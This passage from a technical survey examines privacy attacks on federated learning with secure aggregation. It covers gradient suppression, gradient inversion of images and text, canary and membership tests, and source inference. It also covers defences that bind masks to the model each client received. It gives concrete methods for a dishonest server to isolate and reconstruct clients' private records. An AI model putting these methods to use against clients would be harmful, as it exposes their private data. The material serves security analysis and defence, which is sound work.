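| Client | Input | Adds | Subtracts | Sends (mod 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 31 and 58 | nothing | 93 |
| B | 0 | 12 | 31 | 81 |
| C | 0 | nothing | 58 and 12 | 30 |

The three messages add up to 204, which leaves A's input, 4. A sends the same number as in the honest round, and each message on its own still looks random to the server.

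Under FedAvg, clients return parameters instead of gradients. A parameter whose gradient is zero doesn't change, no matter how many local steps a client runs, so B and C return the values the server sent them, and the server can subtract these from the sum. Suppose the server sends A a value of 0.50 for one parameter and sends B and C $-1$. A's training lowers its value to 0.46, while B and C return $-1$. The server receives the sum $-1.54$ and subtracts the two known values to get A's 0.46. A's training therefore changed the parameter by $-0.04$, so with a learning rate of 0.01, the gradients in A's local steps must have added up to 4.

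For $n$ clients, a disabled model $\tilde{w}$ and a sum $v$, the server computes

$$w_A = v - (n-1)\,\tilde{w}$$

If clients weight their parameters by the number of examples they hold, the server also needs those counts. In the protocol that Pasquini and colleagues describe, clients send these counts to the server openly.

The attack works on a group of any size, because the sum of one update and 9,999 zeros is just that update. Requiring a minimum number of participants, such as 667 of 1,000 clients, doesn't prevent it, because the server can let all 1,000 take part. The server needs no Sybil clients or accomplices, and the attack works even if every client's key is verified through a trusted register. The server needs one round to get one target's update and $n$ rounds to get the update of every client in a group of $n$. It can run honest rounds in between so that the training still makes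 progress.

The server also knows whose update it has, because it chose which client would get the normal model. Gradient suppression therefore removes both the dilution and the anonymity that people expected from adding the clients' updates together.

### Why a better protocol would not help

Pasquini and colleagues do not attack any particular secure aggregation protocol. Their attack works just as well against the ideal third party from the security proofs, which announces only the total $f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_i x_i$. Gradient suppression then gives

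$$f(0, \dots, 0, x_A, 0, \dots, 0) = x_A$$

Improving how the numbers are added cannot change that. The definition of security requires only that the server learn nothing beyond what it can work out from the total, and here it can work out all of $x_A$ from the total.

Pasquini's group concludes that the fault comes from combining two methods that each work as intended. The proofs take the clients' inputs as given, but in federated learning the server can shape those inputs through the model. Neither Bonawitz's group nor Bell's claimed to prove anything about the training as a whole.

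Pasquini's group describes this in software terms as improper input validation, because the client trains whatever model an untrusted party sends it. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) also attributes the attack to misuse of secure aggregation and a lack of parameter validation.

Encrypting the model doesn't necessarily prevent the attack. Some systems use fully homomorphic encryption, which lets the server compute with parameters it cannot read, but the server can still multiply those parameters by zero before sending them out. It then needs one colluding client to decrypt the result. Trusted hardware that runs only approved server code would block the attack if it worked perfectly, but Pasquini and colleagues point out that such hardware is vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from indirect information such as timing.

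### How much of the security was false

Pasquini and colleagues write that current implementations offer only a "false sense of security", and that secure aggregation makes federated learning no safer than it would be without it. The criticism is fair where the server is malicious. Bonawitz's and Bell's theorems cover malicious servers, but they are not a guarantee for the whole training process, and the attack stays within the limits they set.

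The result does not apply to an honest-but-curious server, which sends everyone the same model and receives the sum of many real updates, so secure aggregation still hides each one. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) describes an honest-but-curious server as the assumption behind most deployed systems. Secure aggregation also helps if someone breaks into an honest server later, because its records of past rounds contain only totals.

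Secure aggregation still gives clients some protection against a malicious server, so "no safer" is slightly overstated. Without it, the server receives every client's update in every round just by following the protocol, and leaves no trace. To isolate one client's update under secure aggregation, the server has to send a disabled model to every other client in that round, and any of them could keep it as evidence.

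This is reassuring only to the extent that an honest-but-curious server is a realistic assumption. In *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need*, a master's-level argument from first principles, Gilbert (2022) reasons that a server people cannot trust with their data may not follow the protocol either. His attack uses Sybil clients and assumes that whoever runs the key register might collude with the server. Pasquini's group reaches a similar conclusion while assuming the register is trustworthy. Gilbert proposes that clients add noise in proportion to the size of the group, so that nobody can invert a single update.

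The experimental evidence for gradient suppression is modest, but the isolation follows from simple algebra. Pasquini's group ran an existing inversion method on isolated gradients, showed examples of reconstructed images from two datasets, and published its code. The group reports no use of the attack against a deployed system. Such use would be hard to document, because a client that never inspects its gradients has no reason to record that one was zero.

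### Refusing to submit a zero gradient

Pasquini and colleagues also proposed a simple defence. A gradient of zero almost never occurs in honest training, so a client that finds one can refuse to take part in the aggregation. With 1,000 clients and a threshold of 667, the 999 clients other than the target would refuse. Even if the server controlled 333 of them, the most the theorem allows, it would have only 334 participants including the target, too few to remove the masks.

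The check's weakness is that the target client depends entirely on the others to run it. The target receives the normal model and computes a normal gradient, and the other clients cannot warn it directly because they have no connection to it. If their software lacks the check, the target cannot protect itself.

The check also has to make an exception for the last layer's bias, if the model has one. Pasquini and colleagues say that a silenced client's gradients are all zero, but by their own analysis this bias still gets a non-zero gradient. A client that raised an alarm only when every entry was zero would therefore miss the attack.

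The server also does not need to zero out the other clients' gradients completely. It can make them small instead, which leaves it with a noisy copy of the target's update. It can also zero only a few entries, as in the canary-gradient attack from the same paper, and a few zeros are common in honest training. Pasquini's group therefore considered it sounder to make the aggregation fail unless all clients have received the same model, and proposed cryptographic ways to do this.

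Noise can also protect the isolated update. In central differential privacy, the server adds the noise after summing the updates, so a malicious server can leave it out. In distributed differential privacy, each client adds a small share of the noise. Honest clients still add their shares when silenced, so the isolated update reaches the server with their noise included. Clients that collude with the server can leave out their shares, which weakens the protection in proportion to their number. The server can still link anything it extracts despite the noise to a specific client.

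### What one update reveals

Once the server has isolated an update, it faces the same task as a server in federated learning without secure aggregation. What it can learn depends mainly on the kind of model and the number of records used to compute the update.

Gradient inversion often gives poor results for photographs and modern image networks. Valadi and colleagues tested inversion by gradient matching, the search that Zhu's group introduced in 2019, under conditions that favoured the attacker: the client trained on a single image and the server knew its label. Of five modern networks trained on ImageNet, only Swin-T revealed the image's coarse structure and colours. With two images in the batch, that reconstruction also became noise. The attack also failed on three object detectors in normal training, even with a single image.

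The attack's success depended on small details of the network. It recovered recognisable content from batches of 16 small images on a version of ResNet18 that applies normalisation and ReLU before each convolution, but failed on the original version, which applies them after. The original version became vulnerable when clients normalised with fixed averages instead of statistics from the current batch. Valadi's group suggests that current-batch statistics hamper the search by making the gradient depend on the input in a more complicated way.

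In *SoK*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) likewise concluded that gradient inversion poses only a limited threat to practical systems. But Valadi and colleagues tested one target image per setting and excluded attackers who have a model of what typical images look like. GradViT, an earlier attack they cite, used such knowledge to reconstruct full-size images from the gradients of a vision transformer. They also warn that common medical-imaging models, which are often small and work at low resolution, resemble the ones they found vulnerable.

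Networks that start with a fully connected layer leak far more, because the server can calculate the records directly instead of searching for them. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) starts with the division described above, which recovers a record that is the only one to activate some neuron, and then uses that record to find others.

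Suppose one neuron is active on two images, X and Y, and another neuron only on Y. The server recovers Y by division at the second neuron. It then runs Y through its own copy of the model, calculates what Y contributed at the first neuron and subtracts it. Only X's contribution remains, so the server can recover X by division too. Each image the server removes can leave another as the only one contributing at some neuron.

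The server needs a record's label to calculate that record's contribution. It tries every label and keeps the one that reproduces the observed bias gradient. If no label fits, the candidate record is a blend of several records, and the server discards it.

The table shows the average share of records that this method recovered from one gradient when the server had not manipulated the model. The network had two layers, with 1,000 neurons in the first.

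| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS, phone motion data | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

These figures fit gradient suppression well because its target receives an unmodified model. They apply to a network with random initial weights and a single gradient step, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave FedAvg to future work. Unusual records are the most exposed. In one batch of 256, the method recovered 61 records before it got stuck, mostly records that activated neurons few others activated.

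Such assessments can affect whether a project continues. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy authority concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, and the providers did not extend the project. The pilot used tabular data, which Valadi and colleagues' image experiments do not cover.

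Text is also vulnerable. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the model's hidden dimension. The gradient of an attention layer's weights consists of weighted sums of the vectors that enter the layer. If the batch has fewer than $d$ tokens, these sums normally fill only part of the $d$-dimensional space. DAGER, a 2024 attack, checks which tokens in the vocabulary have vectors in that part, but a little noise in the gradient disrupts this check.

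*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaced this yes-or-no check with a search for vectors as close as possible to that part of the space. Success was measured with ROUGE-1, which compares the words in the recovered and original texts. On Gemma-3-4B, which has four billion parameters, the attack scored above 70% with added noise of standard deviation up to 0.001, while DAGER fell almost to zero. On a smaller model that reads text in both directions, the attack reached 60% with as many as 16 texts in a batch. The server in these tests was honest but curious.

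Such attacks are still possible when clients fine-tune only a small part of a model. *MineGrad* (2026) recovers text from the gradients of LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of the full model. For a batch of $M$ texts, it extracts the average of the $M$ word vectors at a given position and picks the $M$ words in the vocabulary that best match this average.

A malicious server can also send the target client a manipulated model. It can then use the methods that isolate single records, without the other clients' records that limited them by diluting the target's data. In the earlier calculation with 256 bins, silencing 99 of the 100 clients raises a record's chance of being alone in its bin from one in 75 billion to 78%.

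### The sentences recovered in November 2026

On November 19, 2026, the Russian news site SecurityLab published Antipov's *80% чужих текстов удалось прочитать без доступа к оригиналам* ("80% of other people's texts read without access to the originals"), which reported that researchers had recovered up to 80.2% of private sentences word for word from federated learning. The article is based on *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026).

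The server in that paper is honest. It averages the clients' gradients and sends everyone the same new model. The attacker is a client that follows the protocol but analyses what it receives. The attack does not involve gradient suppression or require model inconsistency. Antipov and the paper's abstract describe the client as malicious, although the paper's threat model describes it as honest but curious. Antipov also notes that the work demonstrates recovery under experimental conditions, not confirmed mass theft.

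The attacking client compares two consecutive models. Their difference, divided by the learning rate, is the average gradient of all $c$ clients, $G$. The client then removes its own gradient, $G_{\text{own}}$, which leaves the average of the others:

$$R = \frac{cG - G_{\text{own}}}{c - 1}$$

Secure aggregation would not prevent this, because the attacker uses only models that every client receives. With more than two clients, though, $R$ is still a mixture, and a recovered sentence is not linked to a particular client.

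To find sentences in the mixture, Shrikanth and colleagues first identify which tokens occur, then assemble them into candidate sentences using the language model and check whether each candidate's gradient is present in $R$. They subtract the gradients of confirmed sentences and search again, much as Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi do with images. In a test with 128 sentences from four clients, they found 51 in the first pass and another 49 in seven further passes.

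The 80.2% figure is a maximum. The paper gives it for mixtures with "up to" four times as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension, whereas Antipov's wording suggests that the attack reached 80.2% at the full factor of four. The attack recovered 41% to 43% of 512 short sentences, whether they came from 64 clients or from four, and the rate approached zero in larger mixtures. The claimed precision of 100% also did not hold for longer texts. With a limit of 96 tokens per text, a third of the sentences the attack reported as genuine were wrong.

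The full method also works only on models such as Pythia and GPT-J, which share a particular internal layout, and a reduced version for other models is less precise. In the 128-sentence test, limiting gradient size did not affect recovery, but Gaussian noise reduced the number of recovered sentences from 100 to zero at every level that Shrikanth's group tried.

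## Finding out which client holds a given record (from 2022)

To find out whose device trained on a photograph or document it already has, a server needs only a yes or no about each client and doesn't have to reconstruct the record. Tracking a client's data can mean finding the holder of a known record in this way, attributing a reconstructed record to the client it came from, or following one client over many rounds and combining what each round reveals. Most published measurements concern known records.

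### A parameter that reacts to one record

Gradient suppression zeroes the gradients of a client's whole model. In the same paper, Pasquini and colleagues describe the canary-gradient attack, a less conspicuous version that targets only a few parameters. The server sends the target client a model in which these parameters get a non-zero gradient only if the chosen record is in the client's batch. It sends every other client a model in which these parameters get a zero gradient whatever the data. The clients train all the other parameters as usual.

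Suppose the server wants to know whether A has a certain photograph. If A's batch contains it, A's gradient for the canary parameter might be $-0.02$. B and C contribute 0, so the sum is $-0.02$. If A's batch doesn't contain the photograph, the sum is exactly 0. Secure aggregation doesn't protect A, because only A could have contributed to that entry. If all three clients had received A's model, the server could conclude from a sum of $-0.02$ only that at least one of them had the photograph.

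An inactive ReLU neuron gets a zero gradient, so the server needs a neuron that is active on the chosen record and inactive on everything else. The server gets one by training the earlier part of the network to tell the record apart from other data of the same kind, such as other faces if the record is a face. This comparison data, called the shadow dataset, can come from a different source than the clients' data.

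Pasquini and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet20, a small image network, using two of its roughly 270,000 parameters. They replaced the network's batch normalisation because clients that use it also report running averages. The server could have read the canary's response directly from these averages, which would have made the attack trivial. The images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The group tested all six pairings of one dataset as the private data and another as the shadow dataset, with 50 target images for each pairing. For each batch of private data, they computed the gradient once without the target image and once with it.

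The canary reacted every time the target was present, so all its errors were false alarms. Overall accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 images and stayed above 96% in the worst case. Since half of the tests included the target, this means false alarms in about 2% of the batches without it, and under 8% in the worst case. Larger batches caused more false alarms because they were more likely to include an image that resembled the target. A false alarm still gives the server some information about the client's data, and the server can exploit this by training the canary to react to a whole category, such as red cars.

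Under FedAvg, the client's own training could overwrite the canary before the client replies. With a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 64, accuracy fell only to about 97% at the largest number of local steps tested. The server can also request a lower learning rate, since it normally sets the rate for all clients.

The attack takes one round, no matter how many clients take part. Pasquini and colleagues add that the server can plant several canaries at once, to test for several properties or to test several clients in the same round.

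### Asking a phone about one photograph

*Perfectly Accurate Membership Inference by a Dishonest Central Server in Federated Learning* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2022) motivates a similar test with an invented police case. A phone maker trains image-recognition software on its customers' photo libraries, with their consent and without the pictures leaving their phones. Police investigating a kidnapping receive a photograph of the victim and suspect that one of the company's phones took it. They ask the company to find out which customer has the picture. The company sends each phone a specially prepared model, has the phone train it once on its own photos, and uses the phone's reply to determine whether the picture is there.

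To prepare the model, the server runs the photograph through the early layers and notes the $M$ largest values that come out, $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_M$. The later layers then compare these with the values $a_1, \dots, a_M$ that a client's own pictures produce at the same positions:

$$b = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\epsilon - \sum_{m=1}^{M} |a_m - \eta_m|\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a trainable parameter that starts at 0.001 and acts as a tolerance. If a picture's values differ from the noted ones by 0.0002 in total, $b$ is 0.0008, so the neuron is active and training changes $\epsilon$. If they differ by more than 0.001, the neuron is inactive and $\epsilon$ stays exactly the same. The comparison needs only $2M + 1$ neurons, because $|z| = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$.

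This part of the network changes only if there is a match, so the test still works after hundreds of local steps. The only data the server needs is the photograph and its label, but it must also know the client's batch size and optimiser to work out how much a match would change $\epsilon$.

Pichler and colleagues used a small image network and four datasets: MNIST digits, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the CelebA collection of celebrity faces. They ran each setting 400 times, and the client had the target image in half of those runs. The client held between 32 and 8,192 images and made one pass over them, or up to four passes over 4,096 images. With four matched values, the server made no errors.

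Fewer values were not enough. The table shows how often the test wrongly flagged clients that did not hold the target image. Each client held 4,096 images and trained with plain gradient descent.

| Values matched | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 90% | 90.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 1% | 3% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Among thousands of images, at least one usually matches a single value by chance. On CelebA, the false-positive rate for one value was 47.5% with Adam, another common optimiser, although CelebA otherwise looks like an exception.

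In exploratory runs, Pichler and colleagues occasionally saw the test fail on CIFAR-100 and CelebA. They traced every failure to an image that appeared in the dataset twice or had a nearly identical copy. The CIFAR-100 training set contained 14 exact duplicates, and the CelebA training set contained 82. Strictly speaking, the test was right in these cases, because the client did hold the picture. But people forward pictures, so in the kidnapping case the test could lead police to someone who had merely received the photograph. A resized or recompressed copy might also differ enough to escape the test, but the experiments did not examine this.

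Pichler and colleagues consider one client's reply on its own, without secure aggregation. They cite Pasquini's group for the view that secure aggregation gives no extra privacy against an active server, but they did not test their own attack with it. They describe the attack as a proof of concept and did not try to hide it from the client. Most of the prepared model's weights are zero, so a round spent on the test does not advance the real training task.

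### How many phones a search would wrongly flag

When a server searches many devices for one record, even a small error rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose a test always detects the holder and wrongly flags 1% of the other devices. If one phone in a million holds the record, the test flags that phone and about 10,000 others. Each flagged phone then has only about a one in 10,000 chance of being the right one, even though the test classifies about 99% of the phones correctly. At the canary tests' 2% false-alarm rate, the server would wrongly flag about 20,000 phones.

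Pichler and colleagues reported no false positives with four matched values, but a false positive could occur only in the 200 runs per setting where the client lacked the image. If those runs were independent, seeing none in one setting rules out only rates above about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. A 1.5% rate would produce about 15,000 false alarms in a million phones.

Pooling the settings gives a tighter bound. The paper tested eight combinations of the number of images and the number of passes. If all eight were run on all four datasets with both optimisers, that would make 12,800 runs without the target image. If none of those runs produced a false positive, the false-positive rate would be at most about 0.023%, or 230 phones in a million. Showing that a search of a million phones would flag no more than one innocent phone on average would take about three million runs without a false positive.

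These bounds also assume that real photo libraries resemble the test data. The failures in the exploratory runs suggest that they don't, because real libraries contain bursts of nearly identical shots and copies of widely shared images. If such a picture caused a phone to be flagged wrongly, repeating the test would flag it again. A search could still narrow a million phones down to a list for police to check by other means, but a match would be weak evidence against any one owner.

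### Comparing the clients' models

A server that sees each client's own update can try to identify which client holds a record without planting anything in the model. *FinP* (2025), a paper on uneven privacy risks among clients, describes two steps. The server first uses membership inference to establish that some client trained on the record. Then, in a step called source inference, it computes the loss of every client's model on the record and picks the client whose model has the lowest loss, because a model usually predicts best the examples it has just trained on.

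Chen, Xu and colleagues turn this into an active attack in *Where Does This Data Come From?*, a paper presented at the 2025 IJCAI conference on artificial intelligence. After averaging the clients' models, the server makes the averaged model worse on the target record by taking training steps that raise its loss. It sends the same altered model to every client. The client that has the record learns it again during local training, while the other clients' models are less likely to improve on it. The server also makes slightly altered copies of the record, for example by rotating or cropping an image, and compares the clients' average losses on the record and its copies.

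The experiments ran for 20 rounds with 100 target records from each of ten clients, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The server's accuracy depended heavily on how much the clients' data differed. The table shows how often it identified the right client under FedAvg with ten local passes. "Similar" clients have almost the same mix of classes, and "different" clients often have mostly one class.

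| Data | Similar, passive | Similar, active | Different, passive | Different, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic records | 18.9% | 24.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Purchase, shopping records | 28.2% | 31.6% | 66.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 13.5% | 17.3% | 42.3% | 63.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.1% | 56.7% | 62.5% | 74.3% |

The active attack's lowest success rate was 14.5%, on MNIST with similar clients under FedSGD. More local training can make the source much easier to find. On CIFAR-10 with similar clients, the success rate rose from 19.5% with one local pass per round to 56.7% with ten, as each local model fitted its client's data more closely.

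The high rates for different clients are harder to interpret. If only one client has many pictures of cats, its model will have a low loss on any cat picture, including one it was never trained on. The server may then pick the right client because of the kind of data it holds, without detecting the record itself. The published rates are also the highest that Chen and colleagues observed during training, and an attacker running a real server would not know which round gave the best answer.

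Most of the improvement over the passive attack came from the altered copies, not from manipulating the model. On MNIST with different clients, manipulation alone raised success from 42.3% to 44.7%, while the copies alone raised it to 60.1%. An honest-but-curious server could use the copies too, since it only has to evaluate the models it receives. On the synthetic data, manipulation in the full attack lowered the shared model's accuracy from 91.65% to 88.51%, although a gentler setting kept it at 90.87% and still identified the source 61.4% of the time.

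Chen and colleagues assume that the server already knows the record was in the training data, so the attack always picks a client, even if none of them holds the record. It also needs a separate reply from every client, which secure aggregation hides unless the server first isolates each reply by silencing the other clients. When clients sent only their predictions on a common set of examples instead of a full model, the server still found the record's source in 50% to 59% of cases with different clients.

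### Tracing watermarked documents through the sums

*FedAttr* (Zhang, Guo and Huang, May 2026) applied client-level tracing to copyright. A publisher licenses documents to several institutions, some of which break the terms by training a shared language model on them. The publisher has watermarked the documents in advance. One kind of watermark rewrites the text to favour a secret set of words, and a model trained on that text comes to favour them too. Another adds invented facts, such as details about a company that doesn't exist, and the publisher later checks whether the model can answer questions about them. Testing the final model shows that at least one institution used the documents, but not which.

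The method estimates each client's update by comparing sums that include the client with sums that don't. Suppose A, B and C hold 4, 7 and 2 as before, and a fourth client, D, holds 5. The server obtains these sums:

| Clients in the sum | Sum |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 13 |
| A, C and D | 11 |
| C and D | 7 |
| B and C | 9 |

The two sums with A average 12 and the two without A average 8, so the estimate for A is 4. Here the other clients' updates cancel exactly. The protocol would reject this choice of groups, because the protocol is meant to leave some of the others' updates in the estimate as noise. The server passes the noisy estimate to the publisher, who holds the secret key needed to detect the watermark.

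The publisher tests the shared model with and without the client's estimated update and takes the difference. This matters because the shared model has already absorbed the watermark in earlier rounds. When Zhang and colleagues applied the detector directly to models with the clients' true updates, it flagged 57% to 71% of the innocent clients. The publisher then combines the differences $z_i^{(t)}$ for client $i$ over $T$ rounds,

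$$Z_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} z_i^{(t)}$$

and flags the client if $Z_i$ exceeds 4. A steady signal adds up over the rounds, while random errors partly cancel.

In the main experiments, ten clients fine-tuned a language model with three billion parameters for five rounds. For three of them, watermarked documents made up a fifth of the training data. The method flagged those three clients and no others in all 12 runs, which covered two kinds of watermark and two ways of combining updates, with three repetitions of each combination. It therefore made 84 correct decisions about the seven innocent clients. If those decisions are treated as independent, the same reasoning as for the phones rules out false-positive rates above about 3.5%. A rate that high would be less worrying among ten institutions than among a million phones.

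The results also held for a smaller model with up to 100 clients, and with 20 clients when only half took part in each round. The method did worse on very uneven data. In one such test, it found only 67% of the offenders in five rounds but all of them in ten. When the data was more uneven still, it also flagged 11% of the innocent clients. The offenders in these tests typically trained on hundreds or thousands of marked documents each, so the results are weak evidence about whether the method can find the holder of a single record.

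The method of Zhang and colleagues can reveal individual clients' updates to the server, although they describe the server as honest but curious and say that the method preserves the privacy of secure aggregation. It lets the server request sums over many overlapping groups of clients in the same round, as long as each group is large enough, whereas a single run of the protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues is meant to give the server only one sum. Instead of averaging the sums, a curious server can subtract one from another. In the example above, subtracting the sum for B and C from the sum for A, B and C gives A's exact value, 4. In the main experiments, the server received 100 sums per round over ten clients, which will almost always be enough to calculate every client's update.

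The paper's privacy theorem limits what a single noisy estimate reveals to the publisher, but not what the server can work out from the separate sums. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse the method to monitor or profile clients, and they recommend rules on what it may be used for. They consider the risk limited because the server cannot detect the watermark without the publisher's key. But a server that has calculated a client's update can run other tests on it that don't need the key, including source inference.

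### Naming the client behind a reconstructed record

After gradient suppression, the server already knows which client holds the record it has reconstructed, so it needs no statistical test. If the server instead sends every client the same model, it can recover records without learning whose they are. It must then attribute them from their contents or by further inference.

Source inference could identify the client that holds a record, and Chen and colleagues mention gradient inversion as one way for a server to obtain that record. Their experiments used original records, however, so the success rates do not measure how well source inference would work with a blurred or partly wrong reconstruction.

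### Following one client over time

In ordinary federated learning, the server can recognise a returning client by its registered key. Secure aggregation hides what the client contributed but not that it took part.

Some systems hide the sender by using a trusted intermediary, the shuffler, which removes the names from the updates and mixes up their order before passing them on. In *Fingerprint Attack*, Xu, Cohn and Ohrimenko (2023) tested whether an honest-but-curious server could still tell which updates came from the same client. The gradient of a linear layer depends on the layer's inputs, so a client that always writes about the same subject or in the same style should produce similar gradients each time. The server compares every update from one round with every update from the next and chooses the pairing with the greatest overall similarity.

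Xu and colleagues had clients train a small version of the language model GPT-2 for ten rounds. With 20 clients, each holding newsgroup posts on a single topic, the server grouped all the updates correctly. With 70 clients, each holding one person's side of a set of conversations, it was less accurate but still far better than chance. Grouping the updates generally became harder with more clients and more rounds. Adding noise for differential privacy weakened the attack but also made the model somewhat worse. Giving each client its own newsgroup topic made the task easier than it would be among phone users with mixed interests.

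The attack requires the server to see each update separately, although the updates can be anonymous. Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates, so these results do not show that a server could follow a client's data through it. The canary tests and Pichler and colleagues also did not follow the same client over several rounds. A server could also link clients by their behaviour. *UnlinkableDFL* (2026), which concerns networks without a central server, lists traces such as who communicates with whom, when participants send updates and which participants appear together. These traces can link messages to a participant but do not reveal the training data.

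In a large network of phones, the server may have few chances to gather information about any one client. If it picks 1,000 phones at random from a million in each round, each phone takes part in about one round in 1,000. Over 1,000 rounds, about 37% of phones never take part, 37% take part once and 26% take part more than once. Pasquini and colleagues also note that a user in a large deployment most likely takes part only once. This limits a dishonest server less than an honest one, because a dishonest server could select the same phone repeatedly.

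Random batches also make the search harder. A phone that trains on 64 of its 6,400 photographs has a 1% chance of including a particular one, so the server learns little about the rest of the library from a negative result. The server would have to query the phone about 300 times to have a 95% chance of catching the photograph in a batch. If the phone took part once in 1,000 rounds, that would take about 300,000 rounds.

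Pichler and colleagues suggest repeated queries for this situation and argue that these are harmless because the test makes no errors. But if the test had a false-positive rate of 0.1% per query, and the errors were independent, 300 queries would wrongly flag 26% of the phones without the photograph. A hospital that takes part in every round and trains on all its records each time is much easier to track, because the server can test for a different record in every round, and each test covers the hospital's whole dataset.

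## Tying the masks to the model each client received (2022–2023)

Gradient suppression and canary gradients that single out one client under secure aggregation both work only if the target receives a different model from the other clients in the same round. With gradient suppression, sending everyone the disabled model would make the target's update zero too, and sending everyone the normal model would leave everyone's updates in the sum. Pasquini and colleagues proposed two ways to force the server to send everyone the same model. The clients can compare the models they received, or they can compute their masks so that the server cannot read the sum unless their models match.

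Both methods stop attacks that a search for zero gradients would miss. For example, a server that needs only a noisy copy of the target's update can send the target a barely trained model and the other clients a well-trained one. The well-trained model produces smaller and sparser gradients, so the target's gradient dominates the sum. Each model looks normal on its own, but either method stops the attack because the two models differ.

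### Comparing signed copies of the model

In the comparison method, each client sends all the others the parameters it received, or a hash of them. A hash is a short value computed from the parameters that changes if even one of them changes. Each client checks that all the models match and drops out of the round if they don't.

Phones have no direct connection to one another, so the hashes pass through the server. Suppose the server has sent the normal model to A and the disabled one to B and C. It can replace B's and C's hashes with the hash of A's model before forwarding them to A. A then receives matching hashes for all three clients and submits its update.

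Digital signatures prevent this. The server cannot sign for B, so it can only forward B's real hash or withhold it. The signature should also cover the round number, so that the server cannot reuse a signature from an earlier round. A needs B's genuine public key to check the signature, but the Bonawitz and Bell protocols already require a trusted register of keys.

The hashes add little data. With 32-byte hashes and 64-byte signatures, each client in a group of 1,000 would receive about 96 kilobytes. The bigger drawback is an extra round of communication, which Pasquini and colleagues call "particularly prohibitive" because phones should be able to go offline as soon as possible. Clients can avoid this extra round by sending the hashes with the messages they exchange to agree on their masks. But if they reuse secrets from an earlier round, they don't exchange those messages and still need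 the extra round.

In a simulation by Ma and colleagues with 1,000 clients, the server waited 10 seconds at each step to keep dropouts down to 1%. They put a full training run at 500 to 10,000 rounds, so one more such step per round would add between 1.4 and 28 hours. Phones with poor connections could also drop out during the extra step.

### Masks that cancel only if the models match

The other method needs no extra messages. In the usual protocol, clients $i$ and $j$ expand a shared secret $s_{ij}$ into a mask. Pasquini and colleagues compute the mask with a pseudorandom function $F$ instead. This function takes a second input besides the secret, and its output looks random to anyone who doesn't know the secret. The second input is the model that the client received. A client with update $x_i$ and received model $w_i$ sends

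$$y_i = x_i + \sum_{j>i} F(s_{ij}, w_i) - \sum_{j<i} F(s_{ij}, w_i)$$

Adding up all the messages gives

$$\sum_i y_i = \sum_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \bigl( F(s_{ij}, w_i) - F(s_{ij}, w_j) \bigr)$$

If two clients received the same model, their bracket is zero. Otherwise, $F$ gives two unrelated values, and their difference remains in the sum.

In the earlier example of gradient suppression, the server sent the normal model to A and the disabled one to B and C, and learned A's input, 4. With the new masks, A still uses a mask of 31 with B and 58 with C. But B now computes 77 for the mask it shares with A, and C computes 20. B and C received the same model, so they both compute 45 for the mask they share.

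| Client | Model | Input | Adds | Subtracts | Sends (mod 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | normal | 4 | 31 and 58 | nothing | 93 |
| B | disabled | 0 | 45 | 77 | 68 |
| C | disabled | 0 | nothing | 20 and 45 | 35 |

The messages add up to 196, so the server gets 96 instead of 4. The mask that B and C share cancels, but A's masks leave errors of $31 - 77 = -46$ and $58 - 20 = 38$, which total $-8$.

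To correct the result, the server would have to know this error, which it cannot calculate without the secrets that A shares with B and C. It cannot work out the error from the messages either, because it would have received the same three numbers if A's input had been 50 and its mask with C had been 12.

The formula assumes that no client drops out, but Pasquini and colleagues say the method also works in protocols that handle dropouts. If C disappears, the other clients help the server rebuild C's private key, and the server uses that key to calculate the secret C shared with A. Because the server also knows which model it sent to A, it can compute A's leftover mask and subtract it.

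### The hash in *Flamingo*

*Flamingo*, the protocol that Ma and colleagues published in 2023, includes a version of this defence. Each pair of clients derives a long-term secret $r_{ij}$ from their registered keys, and from this a new seed for every round $t$, $h_{ij,t} = \mathrm{PRF}(r_{ij}, t)$, where PRF is a pseudorandom function. The clients normally expand this seed into a mask with a pseudorandom generator, PRG. To tie the mask to the model $M$, they append a hash of the model to the seed:

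$$\text{mask} = \mathrm{PRG}\bigl(h_{ij,t} \,\Vert\, \mathrm{Hash}(M)\bigr)$$

The symbol $\Vert$ denotes string concatenation. Because the seed changes every round, clients never reuse a mask, even if the server sends the same model again.

Ma and colleagues say this works "without incurring any overhead". It doesn't add or lengthen any messages, because the hash only goes into a calculation each client already does locally. Recovery from dropouts also stays the same. The decryptors give the server the seeds of clients who dropped out, and the server appends the hash itself. Each client does have to hash the model once per round, but the models Ma's group considers typical have at most 500,000 parameters, or about 2 megabytes, which a phone can hash in milliseconds.

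Ma and colleagues describe the defence in one paragraph. Their security theorem, like the earlier ones, treats the clients' updates as given, so the argument that the defence works comes from the equation above.

### What matching models guarantee

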